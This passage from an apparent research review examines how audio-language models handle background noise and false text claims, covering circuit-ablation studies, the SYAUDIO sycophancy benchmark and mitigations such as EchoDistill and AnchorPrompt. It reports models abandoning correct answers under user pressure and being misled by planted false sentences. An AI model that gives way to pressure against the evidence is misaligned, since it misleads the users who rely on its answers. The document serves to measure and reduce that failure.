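Xiong and colleagues conclude that models perceive the sound but don't trust it, because the models' sensitivity scores are often above 60%. But a high score isn't evidence that a model detected emotion in the sound, since a model could score 100% without using the sound at all. The score compares a clip whose words match the sound with one whose words contradict it, and counts how often the model's answer changes category between "correct", "misled by text" and "other". A model that always judged emotion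 from the words would give the same answer to both clips, and that answer would count as correct for the matching clip and misled by text for the other.

*DEAF* could be used to test the effect of audibility, because it mixes background sounds with speech at five SNRs from −10 to 10 dB. The background is the evidence here, so a higher SNR makes it quieter. If models rely less on sounds that are harder to hear, a false prompt should mislead them more at 10 dB than at −10 dB. Xiong and colleagues pool the five levels in their results, but the individual answers would be enough to check this.

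### What happens inside the model

Two studies of models' internal workings ask whether the evidence from the sound disappears when text contradicts it. Both use clean speech throughout.

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used altered transcripts from Billa's test with new synthetic speech. They looked for the text and audio circuits in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which are the sets of attention heads and neurons that matter most for processing each type of input. They then disabled one circuit at a time by replacing its activity with an average value.

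Qwen2-Audio chose the spoken version of an altered adjective in 33% of cases with both circuits working and in 82% with the text circuit disabled. Ultravox went from 37% to 92%. The information from the recording was therefore still present in the network, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses it.

Suppression may not be needed to explain the results. The effects of the two sources could simply add up, with the stronger one deciding the answer. The published figures allow a rough check. With the audio circuit disabled, Qwen2-Audio chose the spoken adjective in 13% of cases. Adding the log-odds for 82% and 13% predicts 41% with both circuits working, fairly close to the actual 33%. The same calculation is possible for seven of the study's eight combinations of two models and four kinds of alteration. The prediction is within 8 points of the actual result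 in five of them and off by more than 20 points in the other two, once too high and once too low.

If a model adds together evidence from text and audio, noise that weakens the audio should make the model follow the text more often. Noise should matter less if the text circuit blocks the audio regardless of how strong the audio is.

The order of the inputs also affected the results. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came after the recording, but in only 47 to 50% when it came first. Ultravox favoured text in either order. A test that combines noise with false text therefore has to keep the order fixed.

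*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) studied claims about sarcasm and the speaker's emotion and identity. When the text conflicted with the audio, the six models tested followed the text 78% of the time on average. In Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the vectors that enter the language model, so poor perception can't explain the model's errors about gender.

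Banerjee and colleagues then tried strengthening the audio instead of adding noise, by multiplying the audio vectors by up to five. This didn't make the model follow the text less, and at the highest setting its accuracy on clips where the text and audio didn't conflict fell from 100% to 10%. Larger vectors aren't necessarily clearer, though, so this is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a recording with less noise.

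Another way to strengthen the audio is back-patching, which copies the audio vectors from a late layer into an earlier one. Cho and colleagues report that this made Qwen2-Audio choose the spoken version 10 points more often in English. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 300 English questions with different synthetic speech, the gain was 0.7 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 4.0). They attribute the difference to the method's sensitivity to its settings. The two studies therefore don't settle whether a stronger audio signal can outweigh text in this model.

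False text can reach a model's answer by several routes. Banerjee and colleagues blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to a false claim, but the model still followed the claim because the network had already copied it into the vectors for the question and the answer options. When they blocked every position after the claim from attending to it, the share of correct answers about the speaker rose from 7% to 72%. Noise affects the audio vectors but leaves the copies of the claim intact.

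### The direct test: user pressure in a café and a forest

*Hearing is Believing?* introduces SYAUDIO, a set of 4,319 questions for measuring sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. SYAUDIO applies six kinds of pressure. In three, the user criticises the model's first answer mildly, firmly or strongly. In the other three, the user asks "Are you sure?", proposes a different answer, or phrases the first request as if a wrong answer were true.

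The main measure is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes under misleading pressure. The experimenters added either café chatter with music or forest sounds with birds and running water, at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the volume of the speech. They tested Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-mini-audio on spoken maths problems and spoken moral questions. The table gives this share as a percentage, averaged over the six kinds of pressure.

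| Model and questions | Café: half | Café: equal | Café: double | Forest: half | Forest: equal | Forest: double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, maths | 34.0 | 39.0 | 38.3 | 40.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, moral | 53.9 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, maths | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, moral | 15.3 | 15.6 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 4.9 |

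Louder noise didn't consistently make either model easier to mislead with text. In the clearest change, GPT-4o-mini-audio became harder to mislead on moral questions when the noise volume was doubled. *Hearing is Believing?* treats the test as exploratory and concludes that susceptibility was largely stable.

The results could also be compatible with a moderate effect. The percentages imply 100 questions for each model and subject, of which the model first answered between 30 and 89 correctly. For Qwen2-Audio's maths problems, each percentage for one kind of pressure is based on 47 questions and has a margin of error of about 14 points. Averaging over six kinds of pressure reduces this error less than using six separate sets of questions would, because the questions are the same each time. The results also have no matching noise-free comparison, since the published noise-free figures come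 from the full question sets.

The experimenters used noise only in settings that preserved the accuracy of the first answers, to separate cases where a model gives way to a user from cases where it fails to understand the question. But this excludes the case in which reliability weighting predicts the largest effect, where noise hides the evidence that would refute the claim.

How easily text misleads a model also depends on the kind of question. Once a model has understood a spoken maths problem, it can check the user's claim by redoing the calculation, and moderate noise doesn't interfere with that. But when the question is which animal made a sound, the recording is the only evidence. Without added noise, phrasing the request around a wrong answer overturned 54% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's correct answers on MMAU but less than 2% on spoken maths. The noise test didn't include MMAU and MMAR,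 where the models were more vulnerable and where noise would affect the evidence itself.

### The missing fourth measurement

Testing whether noise makes false text more harmful requires four measurements on the same questions: clean audio, noise only, false text only, and both. Mousavi and colleagues provide three of them. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-Omni on SAKURA:

| | No false sentence | False sentence |
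|---|---|---|
| **Clean audio** | 65.9% | 27.4% |
| **White noise, 10 and 0 dB pooled** | 58.8% | not measured |

No study found so far covers the fourth cell, at one noise level or several. SYAUDIO comes closest, but it doesn't test the same questions without noise.

Noise and false text each lower accuracy on their own, so low accuracy when both are present isn't enough to show an interaction. Accuracy has to differ from what the two separate effects predict, and that prediction depends on how the effects are assumed to combine.

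**If the losses add**, noise costs 7.1 points with or without the sentence:

$$58.8 + 27.4 - 65.9 = 20.3\%$$

**If the losses multiply**, noise removes the same proportion of correct answers in both cases:

$$\frac{58.8 \times 27.4}{65.9} = 24.4\%$$

**If the effects add in log-odds**, the calculation uses the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*). These are 1.93 for clean audio, 1.43 with noise and 0.377 with the sentence:

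$$\frac{1.43 \times 0.377}{1.93} \approx 0.279, \qquad \frac{0.279}{1 + 0.279} \approx 21.8\%$$

Suppose the measured accuracy were 22%. Noise would seem to make the sentence more harmful on the multiplicative scale, where the predicted accuracy is higher than 22%, and less harmful on the additive scale, where it is lower. In log-odds, there would be almost no interaction. An experimenter who chose the scale after seeing the result could report any of the three, so the scale has to be chosen beforehand.

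Each of the two accounts from the start of this section suggests a different scale. If a model follows text out of habit on a fixed share of questions, and noise harms the rest as usual, the losses from text and noise multiply. If it adds up independent evidence from sound and text, the effects of noise and text add in log-odds for each question. The average over many questions may not follow the same rule exactly, because some questions have clearer evidence than others.

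Noise and false text can make the model miss the same questions, which complicates the comparison. Both probably change answers most easily when the model is already unsure. In the extreme case, the false sentence would also cause every error that noise causes, so adding noise to it would leave accuracy at 27.4%. That wouldn't mean that noise protects the model from false text. Publishing the answers to individual questions would let readers measure the overlap.

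#### How many questions would it take?

The three predictions lie within about 4 points of one another, so the test needs a large sample. For the additive comparison, each question gets a score of

$$d = c_{\text{both}} - c_{\text{text}} - c_{\text{noise}} + c_{\text{clean}}$$

where each *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of *d* is the interaction. Suppose noise changes the correctness of 19% of the answers both with and without the sentence, and the two sets of changes are unrelated. With the 2,560 SAKURA test questions, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points. With the 637 from MMAR it would be 4.7 points, and with 100 questions, as in the SYAUDIO noise test, about 12.

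A very large interaction would be visible on any scale, and SYAUDIO's results include one, between a spoken question and spoken pressure. Averaged over three models or model families, misleading pressure overturned 14.1% of correct answers when the question and the pressure were both text, 18.4% when only the pressure was spoken, and 18.5% when only the question was. With both spoken, the three scales predict between 22.9% and 24.3% if there is no interaction, but the pressure overturned 41.5%.

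#### Separating misled answers from other errors

To test whether a false sentence misled a model, an experimenter should count how often the model chooses the option the sentence asserts. Accuracy alone can't show this, because it also falls when the model chooses another wrong option or declines to answer. Refusals should be counted separately. Because noise makes every wrong option more likely, the experimenter should assert the same wrong option for a question at every noise level and also count how often the model chooses it without the sentence.

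Some models' accuracy has little room to fall further. Audio Flamingo 3 gets only 8.2% right on SAKURA with the false sentence alone, and the same three calculations predict 1.4%, 7.4% and 6.2% when noise is added. Even if noise made the sentence completely persuasive, the score could drop by only a few points. A milder false sentence, or a warning that the sentence may be wrong, would leave more room to measure a change.

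The signal-to-noise ratio should range from about 20 dB, where noise does little harm, down to a level at which the recording no longer helps. Testing with a recording of noise alone would show how often the model follows the misleading sentence when it has no evidence against it. Replacing that sentence with a neutral one of the same length would show how much of the change comes merely from adding text.

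A test of whether noise makes a model easier to mislead should include true sentences as well as false ones. If the model relies on text more as the recording gets worse (reliability weighting), a true sentence should help it more in noise than in quiet, and a false one should hurt it more. The model could then be easier to mislead at 0 dB and still be using the text sensibly. If false sentences gained influence in noise but true ones didn't, reliability weighting wouldn't explain the result.

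## What reduces the damage?

Training a model on paired clean and noisy recordings recovers a modest share of the accuracy lost to noise. One training method recovers about a fifth of the accuracy Qwen2.5-Omni loses at −10 dB, and almost none of what it loses at 5 dB. Training protects models much better against misleading text than against noise. Passing the recording through a standard noise remover usually makes the answers worse.

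### Cleaning the recording first

Speech enhancement removes noise from a recording before a model processes it, so it can be used with any model, including closed ones. Zhang and colleagues tried four enhancement programs on the noisy recordings in *RSA-Bench*. Noisereduce turns down frequencies where the energy looks like background noise, and a wavelet filter removes small components of the signal. RNNoise and DeepFilterNet use neural networks. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio with three classroom sounds added to the speech.

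| Task | No denoising | noisereduce | Wavelet filter | RNNoise | DeepFilterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate, %) | 10.0 | 38.6 | 18.7 | 24.6 | 22.5 |
| Spoken maths | 33.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 75.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| Spoken instructions | 35.0 | 21.6 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 35.6 |

Across all six tasks and four noise levels, denoising made the result worse in 86 of 96 comparisons. None of the ten improvements exceeded 2.7 points.

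The classroom is a hard test for a denoiser, though. Its sounds did the least harm of the four scenes, so removing them could help only a little, and noisereduce works better on steady noise than on coughs and clicks.

*SEE* found the same pattern with white noise at −10 dB, although such noise should suit denoisers better. It applied four denoisers to recordings of music, environmental sound and speech, and measured how often three models gave the same answers as they had for the clean recordings. Denoising lowered this agreement in 35 of 36 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Denoising recordings that were already clean changed between 3 and 23% of the answers, so leaving a denoiser on in a quiet room also has a downside.

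Agreement can exaggerate the harm. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy instead, also at −10 dB, with three of the same denoisers and the same three models. A filter that works on the frequency spectrum changed a model's average accuracy by −0.6 to +0.2 points. A neural denoiser lowered it by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and a wavelet filter lowered it by 2.4 to 3.0. On speech questions, however, all three denoisers lowered every model's accuracy, by 1.2 to 8.8 points.

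### Why a cleaner signal can be harder to use

A denoiser estimates how much of the energy at each moment and frequency is speech. In loud hiss, an "f" looks much like the noise around it, so the denoiser removes part of the consonant too. A listener may still prefer the result because constant hiss is tiring. But the faint "f" may have been more useful to an encoder than the silence that replaced it.

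Denoisers also introduce distortions, such as holes in the spectrum and abrupt changes in level. The large collections of ordinary recordings used to train encoders contain plenty of traffic noise and hiss but probably few of these distortions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why models cope better with natural noise.

Measurements inside the encoder support this explanation. At −10 dB, *SEE* found a cosine similarity of 0.65 between Qwen2.5-Omni's vectors for clean and noisy speech. Denoising lowered the similarity to between 0.50 and 0.61, depending on the denoiser. In the other two models, all four denoisers also moved the vectors for noisy speech further from those for clean speech.

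In *Focus Then Listen*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mixed a single spoken sentence with another sound at 5 dB, cleaned the mixture in several ways and had Audio Flamingo 3 transcribe each version. They measured how clean each version was by its signal-to-distortion ratio, which is higher when the processed speech is closer to the original clean speech.

| Version | Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | Word error rate (%) |
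|---|---|---|
| Noisy mixture | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Cleaned by SE-Mamba, a speech enhancement model | 8.0 | 0 |
| Cleaned by SNSep, the team's own separator | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Equal blend of the mixture and SNSep's output | 6.5 | 0 |

SNSep produced the cleanest speech by this measure, but the transcript still had an error. Its output had lost energy at the lowest frequencies, where the pitch of a voice lies. Adding back half of the noisy mixture restored that energy and removed the error. This example is only one sentence, but the same trade-off appeared across the team's whole transcription test. At −10 dB, using SNSep's output alone instead of the mixture raised Audio Flamingo 3's word error rate from 27.5% to 37.5%.

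### Subtracting noise inside the encoder

*SEE* proposes removing the noise after the encoder has begun to process it. Its denoiser, Signal Embedding Energy Neutralization (SEEN), uses the noise directions **Q** that Signal Embedding Energy measures. At each of the later encoder layers, it subtracts the part of the activations **A** that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{A}} = \mathbf{A} - \lambda\,\mathbf{A}\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}$$

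The strength λ is normally 1, which removes that part completely. SEEN needs no training and adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the encoder and the same calibration recordings that the measure uses.

*SEE* reports an improvement of 6.7% over existing denoisers. Most of that advantage comes from the other denoisers making the results worse. Compared with leaving the recording unprocessed, SEEN raised agreement with the answers given for clean audio by only 0.3 to 1.3 points in white noise at −10 dB, or one to four questions out of 300. In crowd, traffic and machine noise, it gained 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

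Even these gains may not mean more correct answers. When Luo and colleagues tested SEEN, average accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6 and fell by 3.3 points for Step-Audio 2 mini. SEEN still made Step-Audio more consistent, raising the agreement between its answers to clean and noisy recordings by 2.2 points.

### Choosing what to keep: Focus Then Listen

A standard speech enhancer removes a barking dog even if the user asks which animal is nearby. Focus Then Listen takes the instruction into account:

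1. A separator splits the recording into speech and everything else.
2. A text-only language model reads the user's instruction and chooses "speech", "non-speech" or "mixture".
3. A blending step combines the chosen track with the original recording. If the choice is "mixture", the original goes through unchanged.

For speech, the blend is half separated speech and half original audio. For other sounds, it is 90% separated sound and 10% original audio, which leaves a trace of the speech in case the language model chose the wrong track.

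Yin and colleagues tested the method on three audio-language models without changing them. They treated speech as the target and other sounds as noise for transcription, and did the reverse for sound tagging, in which the model lists the sounds in a recording. They measured tagging by mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Model | Word error rate at 0 dB (%) | Word error rate at −10 dB (%) | Tagging score at 0 dB (%) | Tagging score at −10 dB (%) |
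|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 4.7 → 4.6 | 27.5 → 25.4 | 31.0 → 38.2 | 27.4 → 31.6 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 5.8 → 5.4 | 31.7 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 27.9 | 16.3 → 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.6 → 3.4 | 20.4 → 18.6 | 34.8 → 40.3 | 31.3 → 37.3 |

The method improves recognition of other sounds masked by speech much more than recognition of speech masked by other sounds. If the separator worked perfectly, the equal blend would contain all of the speech and half the amplitude of the noise. This would raise the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by 6 dB, from −10 dB to −4 dB for example. Audio Flamingo 3's unaided error rate is 10.5% at −5 dB, so a perfect separator should reduce its error rate on −10 dB recordings to about 10% or lower, but the actual rate with the method was 25.4%.

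Replacing SNSep with SE-Mamba narrows that gap slightly. Audio Flamingo 3's error rate fell to 23.8% at −10 dB and from 10.5% to 8.1% at −5 dB. So enhancement can help transcription if the model also receives some of the original sound, while the experiments with standard denoisers in *RSA-Bench* and *SEE* replaced the recording completely. The gains may be slightly overstated because the team chose the blending proportions on the same benchmark it used to report the gains.

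The method helped less consistently on questions that require reasoning, and its gains on speech questions were small. On 130 questions about other sounds, letting ChatGPT 5.2 choose the track raised accuracy from 35.4% to 42.3% at 10 dB (nine more correct answers) and from 34.6% to 38.5% at −10 dB (five more). ChatGPT chose the intended track for only 47.7% of these questions, but accuracy was no higher at any noise level when the system was always given the intended track. The smaller model Qwen3-8B always chose "mixture" for these questions, so the method had no effect.

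### Correcting the transcript

Before most of this work, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the damage in the transcript. Their method, RobustGER, gives a language model several candidate transcripts from a speech recogniser and trains it to write the correct one. Candidates tend to differ more when the recording is noisier, so the method also uses those differences to measure the noise and passes that measure to the language model.

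Correcting the recogniser's candidate transcripts suits a pipeline that transcribes first. It can recover a word that appears in only one candidate, or one that the context makes likely, but it can hardly restore a rare name that the recogniser missed in every candidate. An audio-language model that answers directly produces no candidates to correct.

### EchoDistill: the clean recording as a teacher

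Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy data plays the model a noisy recording and trains it to produce the correct answer. EchoDistill also uses the clean version of the same recording. A model's behaviour on the clean version shows what it would have done without the noise, and training pushes its behaviour on the noisy version towards that:

1. Make two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen, and only the student learns.
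2. Give the student the noisy recording and the question, and sample several answers.
3. Give the teacher the clean recording and the same question, followed by each of the student's answers. At every token, compare the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the possible next tokens.
4. Reward the answers that are correct. Add a bonus to a correct answer if the student's probabilities were close to the teacher's.
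5. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's and its better-rewarded answers become more likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the *T* tokens of the answer:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t*, and *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*v*) is the student's. Suppose the answer is a single token. The teacher assigns 90% to "dog" and 10% to "cat" from the clean recording, while the student assigns them 40% and 60% from the noisy one. Then *D* is 0.55. If training brings the student to 85% and 15%, *D* falls to about 0.01. The bonus is proportional to *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>, so it rises from 58% of its maximum to 99%.

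Using the student's own answers matters because each token depends on the earlier ones. If noise has already led the student to make a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there, which a single reference answer can't do. Because the teacher can also be wrong, only correct answers receive the bonus.

After training, the student runs alone, at the same cost as the original model. Luo and colleagues trained on 14,397 examples from MMAR with ten types of noise, at seven SNRs from 30 to −10 dB. They tested on 3,600 examples from MMAU, all at −10 dB. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni:

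| Training | Accuracy at −10 dB (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33 | 76.56 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on noisy recordings | 60.31 | 76.56 | 5.7 |
| Fine-tuning with added noise | 60.00 | 76.56 | 3.9 |
| EchoDistill | 62.94 | 77.56 | 21.0 |

The last column divides the gain by 17.2 points, the gap between the untrained model's accuracy on clean and noisy speech. EchoDistill's gain of 3.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.8 points. The model corrected 297 earlier errors but got 167 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

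Every part of EchoDistill seems to contribute, but the evidence for its exact combination of parts is weak. Matching the teacher's probabilities without any rewards gave 61.15%, half of the full gain. A more standard combination of rewards and a clean-audio teacher gave 61.50%. When Luo and colleagues compared the two combinations on fresh noise samples, EchoDistill led by 1.2 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.7. Using a clean-audio teacher probably matters more than how EchoDistill uses it.

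### At which noise levels does EchoDistill help?

The headline figures apply only to −10 dB. On a smaller set of 1,200 questions, the gain for Qwen2.5-Omni shrank quickly as the noise became quieter:

| SNR | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | +6.0 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |

Someone using a voice assistant in a moderately noisy room would therefore notice no benefit. Other models also gained less than Qwen2.5-Omni. At −10 dB, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points for Step-Audio 2 mini and 0.9 for MiniCPM-o 2.6. Even Qwen2.5-Omni improved mostly on environmental sounds, where its accuracy rose by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 on speech and 0.2 on music.

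A control experiment raises doubts about how much of EchoDistill's gain comes from better use of the audio. Luo and colleagues replaced the noisy recordings with silence and asked the same 1,200 questions. The original model's accuracy dropped only from 57.3% to 55.0%, so it was getting very little from the sound at −10 dB. EchoDistill scored 63.3% with the noisy recordings and 59.3% with silence, so its lead over the original model was 6 points with noise and still 4.3 points with silence. The training may have taught the model to guess better from the wording or to handle multiple-choice questions better. Luo and colleagues caution that stronger use of the audio doesn't explain the entire gain.

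The benefit was smaller for noise types absent from training. In rain, waves, thunder and three other sounds, accuracy rose by 2.0 points at −10 dB, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and by 0.8 points across −10, −5 and 0 dB combined, which was not. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points under reverberation, clipping, filtering, compression and narrow bandwidth. However, it rose by 4.5 points at −10 dB on DREAM-TTS, a separate set of spoken-dialogue questions.

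The effect on clean-audio accuracy also depends on the test. On 470 question pairs chosen for an experiment with localised noise, EchoDistill's clean accuracy was 1.9 points below the original model's. Fine-tuning on noisy recordings lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points on the same pairs but did not change the MMAU score.

### AnchorPrompt: eight learned vectors

AnchorPrompt, a method by Mousavi and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and inserts eight extra vectors between the audio vectors and the question. These vectors have the same form as those for text tokens but don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts their values to make the frozen model behave as desired. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the eight vectors contain 28,672 numbers in total, less than 0.001% of the model's parameter count.

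The training data consists of 1,200 questions from SAKURA, MMAU and MMAR, each with several altered versions. The unmodified model's answer to the clean version, right or wrong, is the target for versions with white noise from 20 to −10 dB, partial masking, or misleading text or speech. For total silence and white noise at −20 dB, the target is "CANNOT DETERMINE". Training took about three hours on one GPU for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, and nine for Qwen3-Omni.

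The table shows how accuracy changed on separate test recordings. The noise figures combine the results at 10 and 0 dB, and the fifth column gives the accuracy loss from noise before and after training.

| Model | Question set | Change on clean audio (points) | Change in noise (points) | Loss from noise (points) | Change with a false sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SAKURA | +9.2 | +9.8 | 7.1 → 6.5 | +45.8 |
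| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | −0.1 | −0.6 | 5.6 → 6.1 | +35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAR | +8.1 | +10.4 | 8.0 → 5.7 | +37.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | SAKURA | +6.3 | +9.2 | 4.1 → 1.2 | +43.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MMAU | +1.9 | +7.5 | 7.6 → 2.0 | +36.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | MMAR | +7.5 | +15.9 | 11.8 → 3.4 | +36.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SAKURA | −1.2 | +2.9 | 6.8 → 2.7 | +59.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | MMAU | −1.1 | −2.2 | 1.9 → 3.0 | +42.5 |
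| Audio Flamingo 3 | MMAR | +1.4 | +0.1 | 4.0 → 5.3 | +36.6 |

Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's improvement in noise also appears on clean audio. Before training, the model declined to answer 16.2% of the clean SAKURA questions, and afterwards it declined none. Refusals count as errors, so this change alone raises accuracy, even if the model understands the audio no better. After training, only Qwen3-Omni lost clearly less accuracy to noise than before on all three question sets. It also stopped refusing questions on clean audio. If it had been refusing more often in noise than in quiet, the end of those refusals could explain part of the smaller loss.

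#### Resistance to false sentences

The protection against misleading text restored accuracy to within a few points of its clean level in most cases where the prompt contained a false sentence. It also greatly reduced the damage from a wrong answer spoken inside the recording, raising accuracy on SAKURA by 30 to 39 points.

The false sentences in training and testing come from the same seven templates, and the option they assert is always wrong. A model could therefore learn to rule out whichever option the sentence names instead of checking it against the sound. Qwen3-Omni's results on SAKURA hint slightly at this, since it scored 80.2% with a false sentence and 79.3% without one. Adding true sentences would help test for this, because a model that had learned to reject such sentences would do worse, while one that had learned to ignore them would be unaffected.

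#### Learning to decline

AnchorPrompt also made all three models decline most questions when the audio contained no usable evidence. They picked an option on at most 6.7% of questions in total silence and at most 13.4% in white noise at −20 dB. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered every such question before. With AnchorPrompt, the models still declined no more than 0.3% of questions on clean recordings.

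Both conditions were part of the training, as Mousavi and colleagues point out, so the results don't show that the models can detect missing evidence in general. Loud rain or a crowd might not trigger a refusal. Whether the model is trained to refuse also depends on the noise level instead of on what is still audible. At −10 dB, the target is always the answer to the clean recording, so the model learns to answer even when the noise has hidden the sound it needs.

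Reverberation was not in the training data, so it gives a limited test of whether the benefit of training extends to unfamiliar distortions. The average loss of accuracy across the nine combinations shrank from 6.4 to 5.5 points, but the loss grew in four of them. Mousavi and colleagues didn't test other kinds of noise.

#### A written instruction instead

Writing an instruction would be easier than training, so the team placed one in the same position as the eight vectors. They told the model to rely on audible evidence, to answer if that evidence supported an option despite the noise, and to decline otherwise.

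The instruction lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in every condition. On clean MMAR recordings, the model's refusals rose from 14.4% to 33.4% and its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 43.3%. On SAKURA with a false sentence present, the instruction lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 17.2%. The other two models changed little. The team tested only one instruction, so better wording might help, but that instruction already described the desired behaviour quite precisely.

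### Cost, access and transfer

The methods differ in what they require as much as in what they achieve.

| Method | What it requires | Extra work for each request | Effect on clean audio | Noise outside its training or calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard denoising | Only the recording | Running the denoiser | Changes 3–23% of answers | Usually lowers scores |
| SEEN | Access to the encoder; recordings of the noise alone | Almost none | Changes 0.3–3.7% of answers | Depends on similarity to the calibration noise |
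| Focus Then Listen | The recording and the instruction | A separator and a language model call | Almost none on transcription | Handles varied everyday sounds without retraining |
| EchoDistill | All model weights; paired recordings with correct answers | None | +1.0 points on MMAU, −1.9 on another test | +2.0 points at −10 dB, no gain at 0 dB |
| AnchorPrompt | Access to the weights, which stay fixed; 1,200 training questions | Eight extra vectors | −1.2 to +9.2 points | Small average gain in reverberation; other noise untested |

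Training AnchorPrompt takes much less compute than training a full model, and an operator can remove it by leaving out the eight vectors. EchoDistill takes more compute because the student generates several answers to every training question and both copies process each answer.

Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface can do neither, but can clean the recording and blend it with the original, or take a majority vote over several responses. Voting made answers more consistent when the audio was irrelevant, but it costs several times as much. It also can't restore a word that the noise has covered, and if the model consistently mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", every response may give the wrong number.
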